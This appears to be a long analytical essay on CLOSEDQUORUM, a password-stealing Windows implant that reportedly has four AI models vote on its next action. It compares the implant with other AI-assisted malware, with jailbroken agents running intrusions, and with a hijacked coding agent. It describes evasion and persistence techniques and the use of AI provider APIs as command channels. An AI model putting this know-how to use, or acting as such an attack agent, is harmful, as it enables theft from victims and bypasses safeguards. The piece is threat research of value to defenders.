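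The autonomous attacks therefore compromised nobody. Working by hand, the same attacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. Across both approaches, he tried to break into more than 460 targets. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that Unit 42 had also written that it could confirm only three successes across the whole operation. Unit 42's report now lists both the three thefts and the 11 servers as confirmed.

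Unit 42 judged that the agent failed only narrowly, since targets with weaker settings would have been open to attack. That is plausible, though the agent still did not get in. Unit 42 also estimated that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. This is harder to accept, because Unit 42 gives no calculation and a person with ordinary scanning tools would hardly need hundreds of hours to check 40 machines.

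This case supports Fetterman's claim that software can take over a phase of an attack, here the search for targets and the first attempts to break in. It also weakens his contrast between past and present attacks. He wrote that people had remained in charge of selecting targets and guiding execution, but Unit 42 had described an agent doing both almost two months before he published. CLOSEDQUORUM looks more like one step in a gradual change than the start of one.

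### Longer attacks in the autumn of 2026

The best real example of an attack continuing while its operator was away became public after Fetterman's post. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports research by Malbear Labs on an agent that spent more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications company and 13 organisations hosted on its systems. The operator chose which part of the network to attack, put three machines off limits and otherwise sent brief messages such as "Go on". The agent changed its approach without instructions when security software blocked it.

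The scale of the damage is less certain. The agent reported reaching what Malbear described as millions of patient records, but Malbear did not say whether it had checked this with the victims or whether all 13 organisations had suffered a breach.

A person was more closely involved in the operation with the most victims. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign in which a Chinese-linked espionage group used agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Transcripts recovered by the security company CrowdStrike show the operator stepping in at decision points. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company said about 140 of the targets were compromised, although its report confirmed further activity after the break-in at only nine. A CrowdStrike executive said an attacker at a keyboard typically sends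 up to 40 commands an hour, while this group's agents could exceed 1,500.

That greatly increases the speed and scale of attacks, but they still have a human operator. It suggests that attackers can get much of the benefit of AI while still making the important decisions themselves. One person can direct many intrusions at once, stepping in only occasionally.

Investigators often can't tell how much of an attack a person carried out, because commands look much the same to the victim whether a person or an agent sends them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* (2026) describes an attack that reached customer records seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft detected. Microsoft concluded that an AI framework had assisted parts of the operation, but that the evidence did not establish complete autonomy.

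Much of the detailed evidence on how attackers divide the work therefore comes from their own records. UAT-10147, the intruder at the Thai ministry, the attacker in Unit 42's report and the operator that Malbear studied all left files exposed on the internet. More careful attackers may delegate more or less than these did.

A controlled test avoids that problem because the researchers know what the person contributed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI models to take control of the research department's Windows systems in a simulated company network, and gave them no further help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, with a median of 42.6 hours. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders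 were working against them, so a real attack could be considerably harder. The test still shows that the strongest models can sustain a complicated attack for longer than a working day.

This weakens one argument for CLOSEDQUORUM's design. A short list of actions makes it easier to delegate work to a model, but capable models can now work alone for hours without one.

### Open-ended tasks and a fixed menu

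The agents in these operations had real targets and could write commands, build tools and change plans. CLOSEDQUORUM has no known target, and its models can choose only from the menu. But its developer gave up more control over that narrow job. The operator in Malbear's case could tell the agent to stop, while Talos found no built-in way to send CLOSEDQUORUM an order.

Freedom to act helped some of the agents and harmed others. After security software blocked one of its tools, the agent in the telecommunications attack wrote a replacement, which CLOSEDQUORUM cannot do. But the agent that Unit 42 studied exposed its operator's whole workspace by sharing the wrong folder on the internet in response to a request. In one attempt that TrendAI studied, the session grew so long that the model lost track of what it was doing. CLOSEDQUORUM, which repeatedly asks its models for one of four words, is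 much less likely to fail in these ways.

The two designs also differ in how much text their models process. CrowdStrike reported that the planning agents in a single intrusion processed roughly 1.4 billion input tokens (words or parts of words). If a round of CLOSEDQUORUM's voting used 1,000 tokens for each of four models, which is only a guess, that many tokens would cover 350,000 rounds.

An open-ended agent therefore makes most sense against a valuable network where every obstacle is different, though the Thai case suggests that a person's knowledge of the target still matters there. A fixed menu suits theft from many similar computers, each with the same few browsers and wallets. Fetterman's argument about the operator's time is also most convincing there, since a small decision repeated thousands of times can take up a whole day. But the more alike the victims are and the shorter the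 menu is, the easier it is to write the decisions into an ordinary script and do without the models.

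## The view that the AI adds little to a fixed program

An ordinary script, a program that carries out its steps in a set order, can steal passwords without asking what to do next. A sceptic could therefore describe CLOSEDQUORUM as a script that stops before each step to ask four AI models which step to take. No named security researcher seems to have published a criticism of Talos's post or of the word "autonomous" in its title, so the sceptical view rests only on the published facts about the program.

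### What the developer left for the models to decide

Only three of the four options on the menu work. If the program carried out each of the three once, there would be only six possible orders. CLOSEDQUORUM's developer let the models choose the order instead of fixing it in advance, as a script would. The models can also repeat an action or never choose it, but that seems unlikely to help a thief.

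Ankura reports that the program hides code inside another process through process hollowing and Early Bird APC injection, and that it uses scheduled tasks as one way of staying on the computer. Attackers used all of these techniques before anyone connected malware to a language model, and the models don't change how any of them works.

Fetterman's post contains an answer to the complaint about the short menu. He wrote that limiting the choices allows the models to "provide reasoning and act independently". The program can act only on answers it already has code for, so this explains why the menu is short, but it doesn't explain why the program needs a model to choose from the menu.

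Malware can also get usable answers from a model without a menu. LAMEHUG contacted a Qwen model to obtain its commands, according to TechSpot. CLOSEDQUORUM's menu avoids the risk of a faulty command but leaves the models much less to contribute.

The models also receive little information about the computer beyond its name, its Windows version and whether the malware has administrator rights. A programmer could write an answer in advance for every combination of Windows version and rights, since only a few versions are common and the malware either has administrator rights or does not.

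The computer's name is the input most likely to be useful to a model but not to a simple rule. If a company has named a machine ACCOUNTS-03, a model can guess what people do on it. But the model can still respond only with one of the same four words, and "steal" searches for the same things whatever the computer is used for. The models also supply some parameters with their choice. Press accounts explain these less well than the rest of the design, so a sceptic can't rule out that some useful judgement goes into them.

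Sceptics can draw another argument from the summary by Capstone Technologies Group, which reports that almost nothing in the request changes between rounds. If that is right, the models may have no record in the fifth round of what they chose in the first four, whereas a script at least keeps track of its place in the list.

Comparing the models with random choice gives a rough idea of how much good choices could help. If the program picked one of the four options at random in each round, it would first pick "steal" in the fourth round on average. Models that always chose "steal" immediately would save three rounds on average, but so would a fixed script that stole first, without using any models.

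The order of actions could matter more than this if security software stops the malware after its first suspicious action, because the first choice might then decide whether the theft succeeds. But the few facts the models receive give them little basis for choosing well. The models can also do worse than a script. If "move" wins the vote, the round is wasted because that step doesn't exist, and a script's author would have no reason to include it.

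### Running unattended and choosing well

Much of the interest in CLOSEDQUORUM comes from two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the program needs no human direction once installed, and the second is that the models' judgement makes the attack more effective.

Matt Olney, Talos's senior director of threat intelligence, said in a comment quoted by TechSpot that AI lets attackers "handle more and different computers" because they have a "very intelligent box" that can ask questions and give responses. An attacker can handle more computers with any software that runs unattended, but handling different computers better requires software that makes choices suited to each one. Olney was talking about attackers' use of AI in general, and some of the agents that attackers used in 2026 fit his description. The published facts about CLOSEDQUORUM support only the claim about more computers.

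*Türünün ilk örneği olan virüs*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, makes a similar argument. It highlights that the malware needs no human commands once it is running, then suggests that the approach could let attackers manage more systems at once and make different decisions according to the conditions on each. The lack of human commands does not make this more likely.

If a random number generator replaced the four models, the program would still need no operator and could still work on a thousand computers at once. It would keep all the benefits of running unattended, although no judgement would go into its choices. The program's ability to run without an operator is therefore not evidence that its choices are good.

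Unattended malware is also much older than language models. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, an article about a worm that researchers built with AI in a laboratory, mentions the Morris worm of 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Robert Tappan Morris's worm spread without anyone directing each copy, and it quickly became a disaster across the internet of the time. If "autonomous" means only that software runs without a person, malware has been autonomous for 38 years.

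A recent theft shows that this kind of crime can require few decisions. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) for 15 November describes an attacker who used stolen GitHub credentials to plant a password-stealing program in tens of thousands of code repositories. The program ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent secrets back to the attacker. The article doesn't mention whether the attacker used AI to write or spread the program. But once it was running, it could steal secrets without anyone choosing the next step for each victim.

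An AI model's judgement can also be useful when the model doesn't run unattended. The criminal whose logs TrendAI studied stayed in charge of his botnet, but the model he used clearly improved the result. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that TrendAI credited the model with 80% of the system's design and 90% of the work of diagnosing and fixing faults. Those percentages can only be rough, but the attacker did none of the debugging himself when he moved to a new server.

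Fetterman listed the constrained set of actions among CLOSEDQUORUM's weaknesses, and he did not claim that its models choose well. In a passage that Decipher quotes, he wrote that the program "exchanges some human limitations for model and infrastructure limitations." This is a fair account of what changes when a human operator, who gets tired, is replaced by models.

CLOSEDQUORUM compares less favourably with a script than with a human operator. A script doesn't need sleep either, and unlike an AI model, it can't refuse a request or return an answer in the wrong format. Using CLOSEDQUORUM instead of a script therefore adds the models' limitations without removing any human ones. It also needs outside instructions, which a script doesn't because its steps are already fixed.

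The disagreement depends largely on what CLOSEDQUORUM replaces. Fetterman compares it with a person at a keyboard, which is the right comparison for an ordinary implant that waits for orders. But such a person, like NodeSnake's operator, can often do much more than choose from a menu. A script is a more realistic alternative for the narrow job that CLOSEDQUORUM's models do, which makes the sceptic's case strong.

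Nobody has published a test that compares the models' choices with a fixed sequence. Talos did not observe a complete run, so there is apparently no public record of how the models would vote on even one real computer. They might agree on a sensible order every time, or they might choose "persist" in every round and never steal anything. The sceptic infers from the menu and the few facts in the request that the choices can't be worth much. That inference is reasonable but untested, and there is even less evidence that the models improve the theft.

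### Why a developer might use models anyway

The developer may have built the four-model voting system to attract buyers, even if it steals no more passwords than a script would. Infobae reports that Talos described the business behind CLOSEDQUORUM as a service for stealing credentials, and said its automatic coordination of several models sets it apart. Such a service competes with many other password stealers. Talos hasn't shown that attracting buyers was the developer's motive, or that anyone bought the program.

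The developer may equally have been experimenting. That would fit Fetterman's account, in which he concedes much of the sceptic's case by describing the program as an early and limited example. He presents CLOSEDQUORUM as a "reference example" of how attackers can hand a phase of an attack to models, and a crude program can serve that purpose. In a conclusion quoted by Help Net Security, he wrote that it "makes an emerging threat model concrete" and outlines signals that defenders can start looking for.

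A sceptic can accept all of that, since defenders can learn from a file whether or not its design was a good idea. A reference example shows that someone has built something, but it doesn't show that the work was worthwhile. Fetterman's forecast that AI will take over more phases of attacks needs support from other cases, where models had more to decide.

### What has changed since the first AI malware

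Similar doubts predate CLOSEDQUORUM. In November 2025, Google's researchers described PromptFlux and PromptSteal, and Axios reported that their findings included the first known case of hackers using AI-powered malware in a real attack. Recorded Future's view of the field was more measured. It wrote that AI was reducing the skill attackers need, and advised defenders against "overreacting to sci-fi scenarios".

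Fetterman's experience gave some support to that caution. After LAMEHUG appeared, he expected "this big boom of AI-enabled malware", he told WIRED in an interview that TechSpot quotes. About a year later he had counted nine families, well short of a boom.

The caution fits the malware of 2025 better than some of the attacks of 2026. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) for 29 November describes one that Amazon's threat intelligence team investigated. The attackers used Cairn, an attack tool with the same name as Talos's toolkit, and gave its agents a list of internet addresses and the goal of taking control of a system. The agents tried for nearly a full day to break into university servers and failed. They then found a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet, in a medical imaging program and used it to get in.

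A script that worked through a list of known flaws would have had nothing left to try at that point. The agents got in because they could look for something not on any list. This is good evidence that a model's judgement can change the outcome of an attack, so it is hard to defend the general claim that AI only speeds up familiar work. The evidence does not apply to CLOSEDQUORUM, whose models could not respond to a failure by looking for another way in.

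The researcher David Lie made a similar distinction when discussing a laboratory worm with Scientific American. He said that worms built before AI could only follow certain instructions from their designers, whereas the new one can learn and does not depend on a single weakness. Researchers built and tested that worm in an isolated virtual environment, so their results show little about how such a program would fare against real defenders. CLOSEDQUORUM belongs with the older worms under Lie's distinction because it can only carry out its developer's instructions, whatever reasons the models give for their votes.

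## Whether it works and whether anyone has used it

CLOSEDQUORUM could steal passwords even if it made poor choices, as long as it ran. To run as intended, it needs sound code, valid keys and a response from at least one model. Talos has good evidence about the code but much less about whether the keys are valid or the models respond.

### What the builds show

Talos examined some of CLOSEDQUORUM's development builds (copies of a program compiled while the programmer is still working on it) and what Fetterman calls the public distribution build.

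Fetterman's static analysis confirmed that the file contains the code for the whole decision loop. Help Net Security went further, reporting that the analysis confirmed the loop works as designed, but reading code can't quite establish that. A program with sound logic can still fail if, for example, a provider has retired the model it calls or changed the format of its replies.

The development builds show that the developer had a way to insert AI providers' keys while compiling the program, which is a practical step towards using it. But nobody seems to have published whether those keys belonged to active accounts, or whether the developer ever got a build to run. Static analysis can't distinguish a cancelled key from a working one.

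The public build has placeholders instead of keys and a dummy webhook address, which is why Fetterman did not see the whole design run. If someone ran this copy unchanged, every provider would presumably reject its requests, and without any votes it would steal nothing. This copy therefore almost certainly never stole from anyone. That is only weak evidence about other copies, because one meant for real use would contain real keys, and its owner would have good reason to keep it private.

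It is also unclear how the models would respond. SC Media reports that the prompt openly tells each model that its role is to plan for malware, so a model with working safeguards has an obvious reason to refuse. Providers also update their models and safeguards, so a successful test in September might not predict the result in December.

Researchers could test the code and the models separately. They often run malware in a sandbox with a simulated version of the internet service it expects. If the simulated service returned a valid vote, they could see whether the program acted on it, but not how the real models would reply. No company appears to have published a test of either the code or the models.

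### How malware can exist without an attack

Fetterman found CLOSEDQUORUM by searching records of files, not by investigating a break-in. Google's researchers found PromptFlux in a similar way, while scanning uploads to VirusTotal, a popular malware-scanning service, according to Axios. Victims, their IT staff and researchers upload files to such services, but so do malware developers checking whether antivirus products will detect their work, so an upload shows only that someone had a copy of the file.

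If Talos found the development builds in a public collection, the developer may well have uploaded them, since a victim wouldn't normally receive an unfinished version. This is a guess, because press reports don't explain where Talos got the builds.

CLOSEDQUORUM is real malware, because its developer wrote it to steal. But Neely (2026), who advises companies on technology and AI governance, writes in *When command and control moves into model APIs* that the findings are "evidence of an architecture, not evidence of an active campaign".

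Talos had better evidence for another program that autumn. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes a Windows implant that takes orders from a human operator in the usual way, but also lets the operator send prompts to OpenAI's models through the infected computer, for example to analyse stolen data. Talos found a live control server, and the name on its security certificate matched text inside the implant. On that basis, Raghuprasad judged with moderate confidence that NIK C2 was "not merely a proof of concept". The evidence shows that someone had set the system up, but it does not identify a victim.

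Researchers are unlikely to find the same kind of evidence for CLOSEDQUORUM, which has no C2 server. Talos's not finding a suspicious server is therefore much weaker evidence that nobody is using it than it would be for an ordinary implant. VOLTA, the password stealer that uses a model to estimate the value of its victims' assets, poses the same problem. Help Net Security reports that VOLTA contacts only third-party services and deletes itself after running.

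### What Talos knows about the author

Talos has not publicly named a person or group as the developer, and TechSpot reports that Talos could not determine who created the program. Fetterman wrote that traces in the file connected the developer to posts on criminal forums related to carding, the trade in and use of stolen payment card details. The posts date back to 2025. Xakep's *Малварь ClosedQuorum использует Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen и Mistral для принятия решений* (2026) notes that the forums are unnamed. Talos often gives the groups it follows codes such as UAT-10147, but the coverage of CLOSEDQUORUM mentions none.

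The link to carding forums is mainly useful as evidence of what kind of person wrote the program. A file full of placeholders could easily be another researcher's proof of concept, like several of the nine families Fetterman had counted. But a developer with a history on carding forums is less likely to be a researcher, and that history also fits a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency.

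The strength of the link depends on the traces, which the press reports don't describe. A nickname would be fairly weak evidence, because two people can use the same one, and a developer can copy code that contains someone else's. An unusual piece of text that appeared only in the file and in one person's posts would be much stronger evidence. For NIK C2, Raghuprasad published the matching name, so other researchers can judge the connection.

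Posts from 2025 don't show that CLOSEDQUORUM existed that year, and the reports don't describe the posts as discussing the program or offering it for sale.

### A possible service for other criminals

According to SC Media, Talos believes the developer intended to supply CLOSEDQUORUM to other criminals as a service. The developer would add each customer's API keys and Discord webhook when compiling their copy, so that customers would use their own accounts with the AI providers and receive the data their copy stole. Infobae reports that the main evidence is that the development builds received their keys during compilation.

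That evidence is weak by itself. Programmers of ordinary software also add keys during the build, so they can store or share the source code without exposing the keys, and a criminal who was the program's only user might do the same. The placeholders in the public build point a little more towards customers, because anyone could fill in their own details, but a developer sharing a demonstration would also remove their own keys.

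The evidence of this kind of business is firmer for Dolphin X, a password stealer described in UT Austin RSOC's *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you*. Researchers at the security company Varonis could point to an advertisement on a cybercrime forum, where a seller using the alias Kontraktnik offered Dolphin X as a subscription with 329 features. One feature ranks victims for the customer each morning. Customers choose their settings, and the seller's server builds their copies.

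Nobody appears to have published an advertisement or a price for CLOSEDQUORUM, and there is no public sign that it ever had a customer. Talos may know more than it has made public, since its comments on what sets the service apart go beyond what anyone could learn from how the developer inserts keys. From the public evidence, it is reasonable to infer only that the developer intended to offer CLOSEDQUORUM as a criminal service.

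If Talos is right, infections would also be harder to find. Security companies often share a file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and Ankura's bulletin directs readers to hashes for CLOSEDQUORUM. Changing a single character in a file changes its hash, so a search for the published hashes would miss every copy that contained a customer's own keys.

### Reports since 22 September 2026

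No one appears to have reported a confirmed infection or a working copy since Talos published its analysis. The latest article to mention CLOSEDQUORUM seems to be Help Net Security's 2 November 2026 report on VOLTA. It compares the two programs but includes no new sighting of CLOSEDQUORUM.

Cisco Talos seems to have published no follow-up to its original post on CLOSEDQUORUM. Its *Threat Spotlight* list, which covers notable attacks and malware and runs to 18 November, includes that post but no others about the malware. Its list of posts about malware protection runs to the same date and doesn't mention CLOSEDQUORUM.

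Other companies have added little to Talos's findings. Ankura's bulletin of 28 September summarises them and reports no sighting of its own. The press articles also rely on Talos, so their statements that nobody has seen an attack reflect only what Talos has observed.

Reports word that observation differently. Fetterman wrote that Talos did not have confirmation of use, which leaves open the possibility that Talos suspected use but couldn't prove it. Infobae went slightly further, writing that Talos found no evidence of use against real victims. Ankura wrote that researchers had not seen "full in the wild use", which could wrongly suggest that they had seen some.

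Eight weeks without a reported infection is only weak evidence that nobody has used the program, because attacks can go on for months before anyone describes them in public. In April 2026, Talos disclosed PowMix, a botnet that had been operating in the Czech Republic since at least December. In July, it described a campaign by a group it calls UAT-11795 that had been running for more than a year.

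Defenders should be able to spot CLOSEDQUORUM sooner than that, because Talos has already published the traces to look for. But a company that finds it may not say so publicly, and a company that discovers its passwords were stolen may never learn which program took them.

### What would settle the question

A copy with live keys would show that someone had prepared the program for use. The provider of each key could check whether the account behind it had sent any requests. A working webhook address would lead to the Discord channel that receives the models' decisions and the stolen data. Either finding could still come from the developer testing the program on their own computer.

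The most direct evidence of use would be investigators finding CLOSEDQUORUM on a victim's machine while responding to a break-in, which is how IBM's researchers found Slopoly. Such a case could also help show whether the design works. The program creates entries disguised as Windows Update after a vote to persist, so if investigators found those entries, at least one model had probably answered.

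The replies in providers' records could show whether the models voted or refused, and the requests could show whether anyone has used the program against victims. Requests that all came from one internet address would look like a developer's tests, while requests from hundreds of unrelated homes and offices, all billed to one account, would look like infections. Neely cautions that it is unclear what each provider can see and whether any has detected the implant.

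These records could also provide good evidence that nobody has used CLOSEDQUORUM. Such evidence is hard to get for most malware. The program can't steal without a vote, so every successful theft must have involved a request to a provider. If all four providers, and any gateway the program uses, searched complete records and found no such requests, it would be very unlikely that the program had ever stolen from anyone.

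## Whether it is the first of its kind

Fetterman wrote that, to Talos's knowledge, CLOSEDQUORUM is the "first publicly documented Windows implant" to apply effort displacement to tactical C2. In other words, Talos knew of no earlier public description of Windows malware that stays on a victim's computer and lets AI models choose what it does there.

### What the qualifiers rule out

"Publicly documented" limits the claim to published discoveries. Security companies keep many discoveries to themselves, and Talos was holding back several of its own when it made the claim. Nobody has published the date CLOSEDQUORUM was written either, so someone else may well have had the idea earlier.

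The word "implant" excludes AI agents that attackers run on their own servers. Without it, the claim to be first would be hard to defend, because Unit 42 had already described an agent that chose its own targets and changed its plans when an attack failed.

Limiting the claim to "Windows" excludes few known rivals, because most of the earlier programs that people might compare with CLOSEDQUORUM also attack Windows computers. The claim could still be true if an older implant of this kind existed on Linux or a Mac.

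Fetterman's claim depends mainly on the word "tactical", which seems to refer to the small decisions within an attack, such as whether to steal passwords now or secure a lasting foothold first, as opposed to the choice of victims and aims. Several earlier programs queried a model during an attack, but Fetterman claims that none of the known implants used one to make that kind of decision.

### How the claim grew in the retelling

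Talos dropped the first qualifiers in its own title, which calls CLOSEDQUORUM the "first reported autonomous AI C2 implant", leaving out "Windows" and "tactical" and adding "autonomous". SC Media's headline also dropped "reported", but its opening sentence restored it. The Turkish site DonanımHaber went furthest, with a headline about a first-of-its-kind virus.

Infobae called CLOSEDQUORUM the first publicly documented malware to delegate its next steps to a panel of four commercial AI models. This claim is broader than Fetterman's because it covers every operating system, and it omits the qualifier "to our knowledge". It is also much narrower in another respect, because only earlier malware that used a panel of four models would disprove it.

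Help Net Security quoted the claim in full but introduced it by writing that, according to the researchers, CLOSEDQUORUM is unlike anything documented before. That is much easier to refute than Fetterman's claim. Other outlets were more careful. Decipher kept "Windows" in its headline and didn't call the malware a first. Ankura kept both "Windows" and "tactical" in its summary. Al Bayan also kept both, under a headline saying no hacker is needed.

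### LAMEHUG asked a model for commands

CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, made LAMEHUG public on 17 July 2025 in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). The LAMEHUG attack began when someone used a compromised email account to send government bodies an attachment that appeared to come from a ministry, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), an English report from SSSCIP, the state service that CERT-UA belongs to. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that it says Russian special services control.

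The program contains written descriptions of two jobs: collecting facts about the computer and its network, and gathering the user's office documents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) explains that the program sends these descriptions to a Qwen model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts openly available models. The model replies with Windows commands, and the program runs them unchecked while showing the victim what looks like an AI image generator.

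The developer had chosen both jobs before the attack began, so the model only had to work out how to do them. The attackers still needed servers to receive what the program stole. According to SSSCIP, they used legitimate systems they had broken into.

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls LAMEHUG PromptSteal, said it was the first malware it had observed querying a language model in live operations. Axios covered the malware as PromptSteal in November 2025, so counting both names would count the same program twice.

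MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in the standard catalogue of attack techniques, describes LAMEHUG as the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack. The entry classifies the program's exchanges with the Qwen model as two-way communication through a web service, a command-and-control technique. MITRE created the entry in April 2026, five months before Talos published. Since the catalogue already treated a model's replies to Windows malware as command and control, Fetterman's claim has to rest on which decisions CLOSEDQUORUM leaves to its models.

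### PromptFlux and HONESTCUE asked Gemini for code

PromptFlux prompts Google's Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus programs won't recognise it. One version requests a complete rewrite every hour. The developer set the purpose and timing of the request in advance, and Gemini does not choose what the malware does to a victim.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found PromptFlux in early June 2025 and judged that it was still in development. The developer had switched off the function that would have let it update itself, and the samples showed no ability to compromise a computer or network. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

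The words "publicly documented" affect which malware counts as first. Google found PromptFlux more than a month before CERT-UA published its report on LAMEHUG, but didn't describe it publicly until November. Talos and MITRE both treat LAMEHUG as the earliest known case, but someone who went by the date of discovery might choose PromptFlux.

HONESTCUE also gets code from Gemini, but for a different purpose. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it asks for the source code of a small downloader, compiles the answer in memory and uses it to fetch and start another piece of malware. The request looks like an ordinary programming task, and Google thought it unlikely that anyone would consider it malicious without knowing the context. Gemini therefore did part of an attacker's work, but the request gave it no sign of an attack and no choice about how to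 conduct one.

Google's researchers first saw HONESTCUE in September 2025. A single account had uploaded a series of slightly different samples to VirusTotal, which suggested that one person or a small group was testing an idea. The developer sometimes stored the final malware on Discord's file servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not link the program to any known group and reported no victims.

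### SesameOp used an AI company as a letterbox

SesameOp is a backdoor, a program that gives attackers hidden access. It sends its traffic to an AI company but doesn't use a model. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) reports that the company's incident responders found it in July 2025 while investigating a break-in at an organisation where the attackers had been present for several months, apparently to spy.

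The attackers left encrypted orders in an OpenAI account. They used a feature that let developers set up custom AI assistants, but only to store messages. The program checked the label on each entry and either waited or ran the entry's contents. It then posted its encrypted results to the same account, with a label marking them as ready for the attackers. OpenAI reviewed the account, confirmed that it had made only limited requests, and closed it.

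A person made every decision in this arrangement. OpenAI's service only passed the orders on.

In Talos's account, Fetterman said CLOSEDQUORUM's foundational design choice was to use AI providers as C2 infrastructure. But this technique was not new in September 2026. SesameOp had already hidden its instructions in ordinary traffic to an AI company during a real break-in, and Microsoft had published the details more than ten months earlier.

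### BeyondTrust described an agent as the controller

The proposal closest in spirit to CLOSEDQUORUM came from the security company BeyondTrust. The 30 April issue of its newsletter, *Monthly Buzz* (2026), introduced "Claude & Control", a blog post about what the company calls agentic C2. The proof of concept uses a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates a desktop much as a person would. BeyondTrust argued that attackers could combine a model's reasoning with such tools to automate control of a victim's computer while blending in with normal use.

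An agent of this kind has to work out its own steps, so the model makes tactical decisions that are far more varied than a vote between four words. A person would presumably still give it a goal, but the newsletter doesn't specify whether that person would need a server. BeyondTrust described what attackers could do and how defenders might notice it, and reported no victims.

| Case | What the program asked the model for | Who chose the next step | Attacker's own server | Victims |
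|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Windows commands for two fixed jobs | The developer, in advance | Yes, on hijacked systems | Used against Ukrainian government bodies |
| PromptFlux | New versions of its own code | The developer, in advance | None described | None known; experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Code to fetch and start other malware | The developer, in advance | None described; some files on Discord | None reported |
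| SesameOp | Nothing | A person, during the attack | OpenAI's service relayed the orders instead | Yes, in a break-in lasting months |
| BeyondTrust's proof of concept | Operation of a desktop | The agent, probably towards a person's goal | Not specified | None; research |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | One of four actions | The models, by vote | None for orders; Discord receives the results | None confirmed |

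### Writing a command, relaying an order and choosing an action

CLOSEDQUORUM differs from LAMEHUG and SesameOp in who decides what the malware does next. When LAMEHUG steals files, its developer chose that action in advance, and the model supplies the command that carries it out. In SesameOp, a human operator makes the decision and OpenAI's service relays it. In CLOSEDQUORUM, the models vote on the next action, so in any round they could choose something other than stealing files.

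LAMEHUG ran whatever commands the Qwen model wrote, so a mistaken command could have deleted the documents the attackers wanted or done something nobody had thought of. CLOSEDQUORUM's models choose from a fixed menu, which leaves little room for either. For this reason, the cases don't quite form a series of steps towards more independent malware with CLOSEDQUORUM at the top.

AI was already essential to LAMEHUG, the earliest case on Talos's timeline. LAMEHUG's developer left the commands for the malware's two jobs to the model, so without the model's output the program would have had nothing to run. This also fits badly with Talos's view, reported by Infobae, that AI went from an optional feature to an orchestrator in less than a year.

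A later experiment shows that one system can combine all three functions. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which researchers at the security company Darktrace took over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a simulated company network. A person then sent the agent nine jobs in plain English through a storage feature of Anthropic's platform. The agent worked out how to do each job, and the exercise ended with the theft of a one-gigabyte file. Darktrace has not seen attackers use the technique.

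Anthropic's platform relayed the orders, as OpenAI's had in SesameOp. The person chose only the jobs, and the model chose the steps within each one. The model also wrote commands, as in LAMEHUG.

CLOSEDQUORUM divides the work in almost the opposite way. Its "steal" action covers three separate thefts, so it is about as large as one of Darktrace's jobs. The models choose between jobs of that size but have almost no control over how the program does them. "Tactical" could describe either the choice of a job or the many small choices within it, depending on how the word is defined. Fetterman's claim is strongest if "tactical" means the choice of a job, because agents were already making the small choices before he published.

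### What was new in September 2026

By then, malware had been querying models during attacks for more than a year, and attackers had already used an AI company's service to relay their commands. Models had also exercised some judgement in real attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported seeing QuietVault in real operations. This program steals developers' login credentials, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for other secrets. The AI tools had to judge what counted as a secret, although the developer had decided in advance that the program would search for them.

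The closest precedent among malware files is a dropper (a program that installs other malware) that Unit 42 described around March 2026. Before installing anything, it sends information about the computer to a language model and asks whether to go ahead. According to an early post about it on X, the malware it installs is Sliver, a C2 tool that lets a person control the computer.

That dropper already let a model determine what malware did to a victim, but the model made only one yes-or-no decision, and a person could take over after a yes. CLOSEDQUORUM's developer added more options, moved the decision to after infection and had it repeated for as long as the program ran. Each change is small to program, but together they remove the operator from the part of the attack in which an implant normally waits for orders. No earlier publicly described implant seems to have done that by using a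 model.

The vote also appears to be new. LAMEHUG, PromptFlux and HONESTCUE each relied on a single model, and no published account of earlier malware describes several models voting on an action. Fetterman did not include the vote in his claim that CLOSEDQUORUM was the first of its kind, and he was probably right not to, because a program that used only DeepSeek to choose its next action would also leave that decision to an AI model.

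### Finds that might contest the claim

Several discoveries since September involve AI that acts with less human help than CLOSEDQUORUM's models would need, but none is the same kind of implant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions allow it to take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. Symantec captured those instructions with a decoy AI service in the summer of 2026 and published them on 21 October. Even if Symantec had published before Talos, Talos's claim would probably still hold, because this agent scans the internet for victims instead of waiting on one victim's computer for its next order.

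The same is true of the system in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), which ran on an attacker's server. VOLTA, which Talos found later, runs on the victim's computer, but it uses a model to identify the most valuable stolen assets, while ordinary code controls the course of the attack.

BeyondTrust's proof of concept is a more serious rival, since the company published it almost five months before Talos's post. CLOSEDQUORUM has no confirmed victims, so it would be unfair to dismiss the proof of concept for having none. Researchers also sometimes include demonstrations in their lists of malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group listed PromptLock, a proof of concept for ransomware that uses a model to write its scripts, alongside programs from real attacks.

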